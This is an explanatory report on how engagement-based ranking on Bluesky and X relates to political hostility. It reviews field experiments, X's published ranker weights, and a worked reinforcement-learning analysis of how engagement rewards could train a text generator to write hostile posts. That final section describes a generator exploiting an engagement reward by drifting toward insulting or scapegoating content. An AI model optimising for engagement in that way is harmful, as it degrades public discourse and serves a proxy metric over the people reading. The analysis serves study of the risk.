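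The Bluesky experiment gives more detail about where the nastier posts came from. Brady and colleagues could separate posts by accounts a user followed from strangers' posts that were popular across the platform. The strangers' posts were consistently more toxic. At the peak, 15.8 per cent were toxic, against 10.0 per cent of posts from followed accounts. According to Kellogg Insight, participants hardly ever engaged with toxic or intergroup posts. A small number of very active people made such posts popular, and the feed then delivered them to people who had shown little interest in them.

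The chronological feed in this experiment was also unusual. The study's supplement describes it as a sample from the general stream of Bluesky posts, and its content closely matched the platform's average. Twitter's chronological feed contains only posts from accounts the user follows. The two studies therefore measure amplification against different baselines, and the 80 per cent figure is not comparable with the Twitter results.

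Bluesky's rapid growth during the experiment, partly from people leaving X, may also have affected the results. In a sample of 2,862 frequent posters, those who had joined after the start of September 2024 expressed somewhat more outrage than earlier members, although they were no more toxic. Their arrival would have affected all three feeds, but it gave the engagement feed more outraged posts to select.

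### What Bluesky users thought others approved of

Each week, participants reported what they thought other people on Bluesky felt and approved of. Those with the engagement feed thought their own network disliked the other party more, especially after the election.

The result for toxicity was a surprise. On a scale from −50 (very inappropriate) to 50 (very appropriate), people with the engagement feed guessed that others found toxic political posts less acceptable than people with the chronological feed did. The gap was 5.19 points before the election and 4.78 after it. Their own approval of such posts was lower too, by about 4 points in both periods. Before the election they even estimated that there was less toxic content on Bluesky, although their feeds contained more of it. (Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic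 posts, but the figures in the supplement go the other way.)

Brady's suggested explanation, in Kellogg Insight, is that toxic posts often attract complaints, so readers who see the fight conclude that people disapprove. That is plausible but untested. By contrast, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four laboratory experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement-based algorithms led participants to overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content that favoured their own side, and participants then said they intended to post more of it themselves. On Bluesky, the engagement feed didn't significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. The simulated studies covered a broader and milder kind of post, which may explain part of the difference. The Bluesky participants also had to log in twice a day and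 engage at least three times a week, which may have made their behaviour more uniform.

### How the "diversified extremity" feed worked

Brady and colleagues first tried out their alternative feed on a week of posts from May 2024. A classifier estimated the probability that a reader would call each post toxic and the probability that a reader would call it constructive. The pilot then ranked posts by this score:

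$$\text{score}=\frac{0.965\,P(\text{toxic})+1.02\,P(\text{constructive})}{P(\text{toxic})+P(\text{constructive})}\times\ln(\text{likes})$$

The fraction always lies between 0.965 and 1.02, but it multiplies the logarithm of the likes, so small differences in it have a larger effect on ranking. Among posts with 1,000 likes, one that is almost certainly toxic and not at all constructive ranks as though it had 785, while one that is constructive and not at all toxic ranks as though it had 1,148. Popularity still matters most, and a toxic post with 2,000 likes would outrank both.

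In the pilot, 4.3 per cent of the posts near the top of an ordinary most-liked ranking were toxic, against 2.9 per cent of Bluesky posts in general. With the adjusted ranking, the share was 2.8 per cent. The percentages for the two rankings come from lists of 250 posts, so the difference between them is about four posts.

In the main experiment, the researchers applied the adjustment only to political and social posts. They also added a penalty for "super-posters", the about 1 per cent of users who post more than five times in 24 hours. The count reset each day, so someone who posted about the same topic every morning would escape the penalty.

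The new feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed both before and after the election, but more intergroup, moralized and emotional posts than Bluesky as a whole. With the new feed, participants guessed more accurately what others found acceptable than with the engagement feed, and after the election they enjoyed the platform more. The increase in enjoyment is the most encouraging result for a company, though enjoyment reported in a survey isn't the same as time spent or advertisements seen.

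The feed's formula penalises toxic posts directly, although Kellogg Insight describes the feed as only limiting the loudest users, without judging content. Some of the fall in toxicity is therefore a direct result of that penalty, and the experiment can't show how much limiting super-posters alone would have reduced toxicity.

The feed also failed at one of its aims, which was to promote constructive posts. It served slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed did. Brady and colleagues found two likely reasons. First, about a tenth of the posts that the classifier labelled constructive also expressed outrage, typically in a line of indignation after a reasoned argument, and the engagement feed amplified those posts. Second, super-posters wrote more constructive posts than other people as well as more toxic ones, so penalising super-posters removed some of both.

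### Replies to posts people disagree with

A system trained on users' behaviour can pick angry political posts even when those users say they don't want them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, looked for the reason in how people react to posts. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and collected their feeds through a browser extension. They also asked about the users' values, with questions based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed.

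The researchers considered only posts from accounts each user followed, which leaves out the strangers' posts that were so important on Bluesky. They estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked "For You" feed. X amplified posts that expressed tradition, societal security and conformity to rules, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for nature.

The researchers used a rank correlation to compare these results with users' own values. It equals 1 if a feed promotes values in the same order as the user ranks them, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. The correlation between users' values and the values that the ranker amplified was −0.150. The next table splits the results by party.

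| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the user likes | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposts | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replies to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Posts the ranker amplifies | −0.229 | −0.041 |

People liked and reposted posts they agreed with, but Democrats, on average, replied to posts that expressed values they didn't hold, apparently to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but the formula that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. By August 2026 the ratio was ten to one. Epstein and colleagues propose a loop in which a Democrat argues with a post, the ranker learns that such posts get replies from this user and shows more of them, and the user argues again. Republicans are less prone to this because the most popular posts on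 X mostly express values closer to theirs, so they reply to more posts that they agree with.

The explanation is consistent with the data, but the evidence for it is thin. The engagement data cover 961 labelled events from 149 people, of which about 65 (6.8 per cent) are replies. Splitting those by party leaves a few dozen on each side. The researchers say the mechanism still needs to be tested causally and with more data. X has since changed its reply predictor, so the loop may not work the same way now.

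The negative correlation comes from comparing every user's own ranking of values with the same set of ranker preferences, which has one number for each value. A feed that demotes posts about caring will therefore look misaligned for everyone who ranks caring near the top, which could be most people. This doesn't mean the feed shows each user the opposite of what that user believes. The party gap held up in a replication, with correlations of −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans, so the misalignment is much more certain for Democrats.

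The values a post expresses also don't show whether it is hostile. A post warning that Gold will wreck the town and a post thanking the fire brigade both express a concern for societal security. The study does show that a reply can be a poor guide to what someone wants to see, which would help explain the low ratings for ranked political tweets in the Twitter audit. Epstein's team has also built an extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's own values. In an article by Stanford University (2026), Epstein warned that it could do little more than echo people's tastes, much as Milli and colleagues' simulated feed kept posts attacking the other side.

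### Opinions moved, but feelings about the parties did not

The largest experiments on real platforms have not found that seeing more hostile posts makes people more hostile. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American X users to keep either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76 per cent had been using the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the assignment switched the ranking on for some people and off for others.

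Switching on the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the opinion questions rose by 0.12 standard deviations. The change was mostly among Republicans and independents.

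Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable change in affective polarization, which they combined with partisanship in one index. The index moved by −0.004 standard deviations when they switched the ranking on and by 0.002 when they switched it off. Judging by the reported p-value, the data would be hard to reconcile with a change of more than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction after they switched the ranking on.

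Switching the ranking off did not move opinions back. The researchers trace this to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed contained about 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed. People whose ranking was switched on began to follow more conservative activists, and those accounts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of these people contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who leaves the ranked feed after years of using it takes along the accounts it introduced. (People who choose the chronological feed may also differ in personality from those who don't, and Gauthier and colleagues could not rule this out as a reason for the asymmetry.)

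The same explanation may apply to an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the platforms' owner, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, these users saw substantially different political content and engaged less, but the experiment detected no effect on their polarization or political attitudes. The experiment only switched off the ranking, and by then participants had presumably spent years following accounts that the ranking had shown them.

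Another objection to the Meta result is that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* criticises the original report for not taking these changes into account, and shows that they reduced misinformation. For part of the experiment, the comparison group was therefore using a ranked feed with less misinformation than usual. This could have hidden some of the difference between the groups, though it is hard to say how much of that hidden difference was in hostility rather than false claims.

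### How a more hostile feed can leave feelings unchanged

The Twitter audit found that ranked tweets made people feel worse about their political opponents, while the X experiment, run a few months later on basically the same platform, found no change in those feelings. Milli and colleagues asked users how a particular tweet had just made them feel about the left or the right, whereas Gauthier and colleagues asked people weeks later how they felt about the parties in general. A tweet can briefly annoy someone without changing their long-held view of the other party.

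The unit of measurement also makes the first effect look bigger. The audit's −0.17 is measured in standard deviations of users' average answers. Many of the answers behind those averages were zero by definition, because non-political tweets counted as leaving feelings unchanged. If the averages were close together, 0.17 of a standard deviation could be a very small shift on the original scale from "much worse" to "much better". It can't be compared directly with the −0.004 from the X experiment, because the two figures don't measure the same thing.

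People who follow partisan accounts see attacks on the other side even in a chronological feed, so the experiments compare feeds with a lot of hostility to feeds with somewhat more. Television, friends and family also shape participants' views. Opinions about a war or a criminal case may be easier to change than feelings about the other side, because many people are still making up their minds about recent events and a feed can show them arguments they hadn't heard. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports a separate experiment in which a personalised engagement ranking led people to more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking tested, even though they rated it as more insightful. Those were beliefs about facts or issues, which can grow further apart without people coming to dislike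 each other more.

Affective polarization did change when other researchers re-ranked X feeds specifically to show more or fewer posts expressing partisan animosity. Switching on a commercial ranker changes many things at once, such as adding much more entertainment, so the extra hostility may be too small a part of the change to have a measurable effect in seven weeks.

If engagement ranking makes politics more hostile mainly by changing what people write, none of these experiments could detect it. They changed the feeds of a few thousand people, while politicians, activists and news outlets kept writing for everyone else's ranked feeds. Participants with a chronological feed still read posts by people who had learned what the ranking rewards, so both groups in an experiment would have been exposed to the added hostility.

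## What changes when the ranking model is built like a language model?

The audits of Twitter and X described so far all tested rankers from 2023 and 2024. In January 2026, X published the code of a newer ranker, Phoenix, whose design comes from Grok, xAI's language model. Despite this design, the version published in January doesn't appear to process the content of the posts it ranks.

Language models are transformers, networks that take in a sequence and learn which earlier items help to predict the next one. Some rankers use the same kind of network but replace the words with a user's actions, such as liking one post and replying to another, and predict the next reaction much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Other systems use a language model to read each post and attach labels, such as "spam", that the rest of the software can act on. X uses both techniques.

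Meta plans a similar change. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company was working on merging language models with the recommendation systems of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). His remark doesn't specify any inputs, reactions or weights, so X's code is a much better case to study.

### What X's ranker takes in and predicts

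The documentation that X (2026) released with Phoenix in January describes three inputs: the user, the user's recent history and the candidate posts. Each item in the history combines a post, its author, what the user did with it and where in the app it appeared. Each candidate combines the same things except the user's reaction, which the model has to predict.

None of these inputs is text. The software uses identifiers to look up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a particular user, post or author. Training adjusts those numbers until they help predict reactions. The model receives none of a post's words, whether the post calls Gold voters gutless or thanks the fire brigade. It can still learn that a certain author's posts draw replies from people like this user.

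When a post is new, few people have reacted to it, so the prediction presumably depends mostly on the user and the author. An author who regularly starts quarrels would then have an advantage with the next post too, even if its topic is uncontroversial.

Later versions may have other inputs. In May, X wrote that it had removed every hand-engineered feature (an input chosen by an engineer, such as whether a post has a picture) and that the transformer worked out relevance from the user's engagement history. But Bekavac and Mayer found labels produced by Grok among the ranking model's inputs in an older code base, which X updated in 2025. The published code had the labels switched off, and the setting on the live site is unknown.

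In the May version, Phoenix predicts fifteen reactions to a post. Eleven are signs of interest and four are rejections: reporting the post, muting its author, blocking its author, and tapping "not interested". Outside readers of later releases have counted between 31 and about sixty predicted reactions. X still combines the predictions in a weighted sum, as Twitter did in 2023.

Rejections count heavily against a post. The next table uses the August weights as reproduced in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's guide to the code. A reply has a weight of 5, so one extra percentage point of reply probability adds 0.05 to a post's score. The last column shows how much the probability of each type of rejection would have to rise to cancel that gain.

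| Reaction | Weight | Rise that cancels one extra point of reply probability |
|---|---|---|
| Report | −234 | 0.02 percentage points |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | 0.09 percentage points |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.12 percentage points |
| Block the author | −31.2 | 0.16 percentage points |

The penalties work only if people use the buttons. A Blue supporter who enjoys arguing with Gold has little reason to block Gold politicians, and one who likes seeing Gold insulted has no reason to report the insult.

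Phoenix also scores each candidate post independently, so at this stage a post's score doesn't fall if the feed is already full of quarrels. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, a later step penalises posts that are too similar to one another.

### Better predictions of the same reactions

Replacing the network changes how accurately the software predicts each reaction, but not which reactions it predicts or how many points each one gets. Even if it predicted replies perfectly, the software would still give an angry reply the same 5 points as a friendly one.

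More accurate prediction can still change who sees a hostile post. The first section described two library posts, a photograph of the new reading room and a complaint that the other party let the library rot. With X's August weights, the photograph scores 0.17 and the complaint scores 0.05 plus five times its probability of a reply, so the complaint ranks higher whenever that probability is above 2.4 per cent.

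Suppose half of the users reply to such complaints 5 per cent of the time, mostly to argue, and the other half 1 per cent of the time. A crude ranker predicts the average, 3 per cent, for every user and shows everyone the complaint. A better ranker shows it only to the half who argue. If the rates are instead 3.5 and 0.5 per cent, the average is 2 per cent, and the crude ranker shows the complaint to nobody, while the better one still shows it to the half who argue.

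So a better predictor could raise or lower the total audience for hostile posts. In both examples, it sends the complaint to the people most likely to fight about it, which is the loop that Epstein and colleagues proposed for Democrats on X. Other users might benefit by seeing fewer toxic posts. On Bluesky, the engagement feed showed such posts to participants who hardly ever engaged with them, and a ranker that predicted each person's reactions more accurately ought to do this less often.

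A simulation provides some evidence that the formula matters more than the network. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt X's 2023 ranker, trained it on posts about the 2024 US election and let simulated users react to its choices. They compared the exposure of posts linking to low-credibility websites with that of posts linking to reliable ones. When they switched to the weights X published in August 2026, which cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5, the gap in exposure did not change significantly. The order of posts also barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between old and new.

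Li and Gao narrowed the gap by adding a gate to the scoring formula. The gate scales down a post's whole score unless the ranker predicts enough replies and quotes, which Li and Gao treat as more thoughtful than likes and reposts. When they replaced the original network with a transformer, the gate still narrowed the gap, and retuning one weight still widened it slightly.

This simulation was about unreliable sources, and the gate might affect hostility differently or even make it worse. In the election data, replies made up 33 per cent of the replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts, compared with 46 per cent on other posts, so requiring replies works against unreliable links. But if many people reply to argue, the same requirement would favour posts that start arguments.

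### What reading the text could change

A language model could tell an angry reply from a friendly one. Engineers could have it label a large number of past replies, train the ranker to predict the two kinds separately, and replace the single reply term in the formula with two:

$$w_f\,P(\text{friendly reply}) + w_h\,P(\text{hostile reply})$$

If both weights are 5, the result is the same as before. If the company sets $w_h$ to zero, the outcome can change. Suppose the complaint about the library has a 5 per cent chance of a reply, 4 per cent hostile and 1 per cent friendly. Its score falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and the photograph wins, assuming its replies are friendly. X's published list has only one kind of reply, so engineers could not give hostile replies a separate weight in Phoenix.

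The label helps only if the company decides to count hostile replies for less. If the weights stay the same, a ranker that reads text could promote hostile posts more efficiently. It could recognise a sneer at Gold from an unknown author and show it to people who argue about Gold, without waiting for anyone to react.

Discounting hostile replies also wouldn't reduce the weight of likes and reposts from the author's own side, such as those a Blue politician gets from Blue followers for expressing contempt for Gold. In Li and Gao's data, posts with angry or disgusted language drew a slightly larger share of their engagement from reposts than other posts did. This suggests that angry posts don't spread only through arguments in the replies.

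X already has software that reads posts. The May release included Grox, a system that sorts posts into categories, detects spam and helps enforce the platform's rules. By December, according to Mick, X was using Grok to label posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says a post with the reply label gets no points for its predicted replies. Mick also reports that X labels posts that insult people and keeps them out of the "For You" feeds of anyone who doesn't follow the author.

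If these labels work as described, they are a bigger change than the new architecture, because they alter what the ranker rewards. Mick could not confirm that the reply rule was live, since one switch is missing from the public code. It is also unclear how much hostile framing the labels would catch. For example, the post "Your rent doubled. Thank a Gold voter." contains no request for replies, and a strict reader might not call it an insult.

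Outsiders can't look up the answer because X left Grox's prompts out of the August release, according to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous set of notes on that release. Bekavac and Mayer found the same problem in the 2025 code, which used labels such as "slop" and "low quality" without defining them. They also point out that language models have political biases, which can carry over into tasks like detecting hate speech. A biased model might detect contempt for one party but miss similar contempt for the other.

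The 2025 code also labelled each post's political inclination, with values including left, right and neutral. Bekavac and Mayer found no sign that the label affected ranking, but the system counted how many posts with each label it had shown each user if a logging setting was on. Such a label, combined with a classifier for hostile framing, would provide much of what is needed to measure hostility between the parties across the whole platform.

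### Nikita Bier's account of the reply predictor

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded publicly in August 2026 to the study by Epstein and colleagues. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, meaning posts written to provoke an angry response. He said X knew that angry replies were causing people to see more of it. In July, he said, X boosted the reply predictor 15-fold for posts by a user's friends, which cut ragebait roughly tenfold.

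His account of the cause deserves considerable weight. Epstein and colleagues had very few replies to support their proposed loop, whereas X can see all of them, and a former executive gains little by admitting that the product was showing people ragebait. The claim about the fix is a company figure, and Bier gave no definition of ragebait, starting level or method of measurement. He also had an obvious interest in the problem being over.

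The size of the boost is unclear too. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow the user and are followed back, making the weight 20, or four times the usual one. Bier may have been describing the added 15 loosely.

A boost of this size could reorder a feed. Suppose a friend posted the reading-room photograph, and a politician who doesn't follow the user back posted the complaint. The photograph has a 1 per cent chance of a reply. With a weight of 20, its score rises from 0.17 to 0.32, just above the complaint's 0.30.

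But the boost also applies to a friend's quarrelsome posts. If the friend had posted the complaint, its 5 per cent chance of a reply would take its score to 1.05. The change therefore reduces ragebait only if friends' posts mostly draw friendly replies. That is plausible, but it will vary between users. For example, someone with few mutual follows would have few boosted posts to rank above the ragebait.

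A tenfold fall is large for this one change, but it is possible because the loop could also run in reverse. A user who sees fewer infuriating posts has fewer chances to reply to them, so the predictor's estimate of angry replies gradually falls and the feed shows fewer of those posts.

X could test the claim by giving the boost to a random half of users and comparing the posts each half sees. Independent raters, who didn't know which half's feeds a post came from, could judge samples for ragebait and, separately, for hostility toward a political out-group, since ragebait can also be something like a deliberately terrible recipe. The results should include separate figures for Democrats and Republicans and for users with many and few mutual follows. X would also need to report how many friendly replies each half wrote, to show whether the boost had replaced arguments with conversation.

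Outsiders can do less to test how the ranker affects users' feeds. *What's missing* lists the live model's trained numbers among the omissions from X's release. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* that people can run the ranker themselves outside the company. X did release a small trained version in May, but its predictions may differ from the live model's. Researchers could change the friend bonus from 15 to 0 and see how the order of posts changes, but they couldn't be sure that users' feeds would change in the same way.

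No published audit appears to have measured out-group hostility under the new ranker. The most useful next step would be to repeat Milli and colleagues' 2023 audit with the same questions, to see whether X's ranked feed still contains more hostility than the chronological one. The new audit would have to record the date of every feed it collected, because X is still changing the ranker. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, said the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). If X gives those predictions more weight than replies, arguing with a post will have less effect on how many similar posts a user sees. Hostile posts could still rank highly, though, because people also read to the end of things that infuriate them.

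## How could an engagement reward teach a text generator to write hostile posts?

A generator trained on engagement can learn to write more hostile posts only if five conditions hold together:

1. The generator sometimes writes hostile posts before the training starts.
2. The audience rewards those posts more than the other posts the generator could write.
3. The reward model detects the difference.
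4. The training is strong enough to change what the generator writes.
5. Nothing else in the training objective pushes the other way.

Most of these can be partly true. A formula from reinforcement learning shows how they combine and why a modest audience preference can greatly change the output.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

A generator's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to all the posts it could write in answer to a prompt. Training looks for a policy with a high average reward, minus the penalty for moving away from the original model, known as the KL penalty:

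$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ the trained policy, $r(y)$ the reward for post $y$ and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over posts generated by the trained policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy more often generates posts that are rare under the starting policy.

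Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a proof that the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a shorter derivation. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one post to another can't improve the total, so $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every post. Rearranging that gives the formula. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), and $\beta$ acts like a temperature. The lower it is, the more the probability concentrates on the posts with the highest reward.

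Suppose that 5 per cent of a generator's posts are hostile at the start, that the reward is the natural logarithm of a post's shares, and that hostile posts get 1.67 times as many shares as other posts. The first two assumptions are invented. The third is the average multiplier for an out-group word in the 2021 word counts, applied here to hostile posts. Because the reward is a logarithm, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the number of shares raised to the power $1/\beta$, so training multiplies the odds of a hostile post by $1.67^{1/\beta}$.

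With $\beta=0.5$, the multiplier is 1.67², or 2.8. The odds go from 5 to 95 to about 14 to 95, so 13 per cent of posts are hostile. If the audience's tastes stay the same but $\beta$ falls to 0.1, the multiplier rises to 1.67¹⁰, or 169. The odds become 844 to 95, and 90 per cent of posts are hostile.

The difference comes from the KL penalty. Going from 5 to 90 per cent raises the average reward by 0.44 and gives a KL divergence of about 2.4. With $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.24, so the change is worth making. With $\beta=0.5$ the penalty would be 1.2, almost three times the gain.

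Both values of $\beta$ are ordinary. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts. Their method learns from choices between pairs of answers, and a reward difference of log 1.67 means that people choose the higher-reward answer 62.5 per cent of the time. So if readers preferred hostile drafts that often, the default setting would in theory be enough to reach 90 per cent. Rescaling the rewards would change the result, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

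The formula gives the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. Engineers often stop early, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. When $\beta$ is very small, the model may also collapse onto a few successful outputs instead of reaching the theoretical optimum, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for pass-or-fail rewards. If the same thing happened when the reward was shares, the generator might keep repeating one popular insult or joke.

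### Jokes and other competition

The example has only two kinds of post, so hostility is the only way to get more shares. Suppose instead that another 5 per cent of the generator's posts are funny without being hostile, and that people share those twice as much as plain posts. With $\beta=0.1$, 85 per cent of the output is then funny and only 14 per cent is hostile. As $\beta$ gets smaller, the proportion of hostile posts falls toward zero.

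Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without a KL penalty, the best policy writes only the text with the highest reward. Strong training therefore makes a generator hostile only if hostile posts get a higher reward than anything else it can write. Weak training raises the share of any text that gets an above-average reward.

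### Posts the generator rarely writes

Many chatbots have had training that discourages abuse, so their share of hostile posts may start well below 5 per cent. If it starts at 0.01 per cent, the same calculation with $\beta=0.1$ gives only 1.7 per cent, because the multiplier of 169 applies to a much smaller number. For half the posts to become hostile from that starting point, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.056.

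A rare kind of post may also never be rewarded, because reinforcement learning scores only the drafts that the generator writes. If each draft has a 0.01 per cent chance of being hostile, there is about a one in three chance that 10,000 drafts include no hostile post. The formula treats each post separately, but a neural network doesn't, so rewarding mild sneers may make harsher ones more probable too. Hostility could then grow in stages from posts that hardly count as hostile.

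The starting share also depends on the prompt. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) describes models that imitated real users after reading some of their tweets. Nearly all the models wrote replies more toxic than was typical of those tweets. So a chatbot that is polite by default could start far above 0.01 per cent if a campaign gives it the candidate's angriest posts and asks for more like them.

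### What a reward model learns from likes and shares

Text alone predicts engagement only loosely. Meta used click-through rates, the share of viewers who click, to train a model to write Facebook advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the reward model picked the better of two advertisements about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

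That is stronger than it sounds. In the worked example, even a reward model that recognised every hostile post would correctly predict readers' choices in only 62.5 per cent of the pairs with one hostile and one civil post, because readers choose the civil post the rest of the time. Errors on single posts also tend to cancel out over thousands of drafts, while a small, consistent bonus for insults does not. If the reward model learned only half of the hostile posts' advantage (on the logarithmic scale), the hostile share at $\beta=0.1$ would still rise from 5 to 41 per cent.

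In *The Politics Attention Makes*, Törnberg (2026) trained separate reward models to predict engagement with posts on X, Bluesky and Mastodon, after adjusting for follower counts and posting time. The correlation between predicted and actual shares on X was 0.36. It fell to 0.24 for a model trained only on posts without links, so links accounted for part of the first correlation.

The model trained on X posts without links gave higher scores to insults and attacks on people's identity, with partial correlations of about 0.11 to 0.12. It gave lower scores to respect (−0.21) and personal stories (−0.22). A generator trained on it would therefore raise its score more by removing respect and personal stories than by adding insults. The models for likes showed nearly the opposite pattern, with higher scores for personal stories, respect and compassion on all three platforms. On Mastodon, reasoning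 and nuance raised the score for shares, although identity attacks also raised it slightly.

So a company that rewarded likes instead of shares might unintentionally avoid teaching its generator to write hostile posts. Predicted likes for X posts rose only until toxicity reached a moderate level, then fell, and the top 1 per cent of posts by predicted likes and shares together were less toxic than usual. Törnberg's data covered posts of every kind, so the pattern for political posts alone might differ.

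### An opposing term

Meta's advertising model tended to write longer text, so the researchers added a penalty for length to the reward. Engineers could penalise hostility in the same way. In the worked example, hostile posts have an advantage of log 1.67, or 0.51. Subtracting 0.51 from the reward of every hostile post would cancel this advantage and leave the hostile share at 5 per cent.

Subtracting 1 would reduce hostility much more. With $\beta=0.1$, the hostile share would fall to about 0.04 per cent, because strong training amplifies disadvantages as well as advantages. But the penalty applies only to posts that a classifier labels hostile. If the classifier detects insults but not scapegoating, scapegoating keeps its full reward and the generator will write more of it.

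### Keeping the better of two drafts

A simpler method needs no reward model. The generator writes two drafts, readers choose one, and engineers fine-tune the generator on the winners. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what this does if the odds of choosing a draft depend on its reward and the new model reproduces the winners exactly. If a share $p$ of the drafts is hostile and readers choose a hostile draft over a civil one with odds of 1.67 to 1, the new share is

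$$p'=p^2+2p(1-p)\times\frac{1.67}{2.67}$$

The first term covers pairs in which both drafts are hostile. The second covers pairs with one hostile draft and one that isn't, in which the hostile draft wins 62.5 per cent of the time. One round raises the share of hostile drafts from 5 per cent to 6.2 per cent.

One round barely changes the share of hostile posts, but it reaches 14 per cent after five rounds, 35 per cent after ten and 88 per cent after twenty. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the process converges on the posts with the highest reward among those the original model could write. They also show that choosing from a very large number of drafts for $t$ rounds has the same effect as training with a KL penalty of $\beta=1/t$. Ten rounds of choosing from that many drafts would therefore make 90 per cent of posts hostile, compared with 35 per cent with two drafts at a time.

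In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used the two-draft method on real language models. A majority vote of twenty simulated readers chose the winning draft, and the training objective had no KL penalty. A majority vote exaggerates small preferences. If each of twenty readers independently prefers the hostile draft 62.5 per cent of the time, that draft wins about 87 per cent of majority votes, counting ties as half a win. At that rate, one round raises the hostile share from 5 to 8.5 per cent.

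Mixing original posts into each round's training data slows or limits the drift towards hostility. In the example, 5 per cent of the original posts are hostile. If original posts make up half of each round's training data, the hostile share settles at about 6.5 per cent. If they make up only a tenth, it climbs to about 59 per cent.

All of this assumes that readers' tastes stay fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let tastes drift toward whatever the model produces. Without original data, a kind of output with a large enough head start takes over, and the audience comes to prefer it. With enough original data, the system reaches the same outcome wherever it starts. Hostile posts could take over in this way, but so could harmless ones. The analysis doesn't account for the possibility that people get bored with what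 they see too often.

Selecting among drafts can change a post's tone even when nobody trains the generator. Törnberg had a language model rewrite nine neutral statements in eight styles, including angry, populist, personal and positive ones, and kept the version of each with the highest predicted engagement. When the rewrites were allowed to stray further from the original meaning, the selected versions became more uncivil, most clearly for Bluesky and X. For X, a notice that people could submit written comments became a post warning that "they can't ignore us if enough voices show up". Törnberg had asked for angry drafts, so the exercise doesn't show how often a generator would write such posts unprompted.

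### Why 67 per cent is the wrong number

The 1.67 in these calculations measures how shares varied with each mention of the out-group, but the formula requires the effect of hostile wording. The 1.67 is also only a correlation, and half of the datasets that Rathje and colleagues averaged came from members of Congress, who have large partisan followings that most accounts lack.

Some of the premium would cancel out in training. Engineers often give a generator a prompt, such as a news story to post about, and compare drafts written for the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. If a post about an impeachment gets more shares because the news is important, all drafts about the impeachment get that bonus, so it doesn't favour the nastier ones. A generator that picks its own topics could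 still get the bonus by writing about the other side more often, without any hostility.

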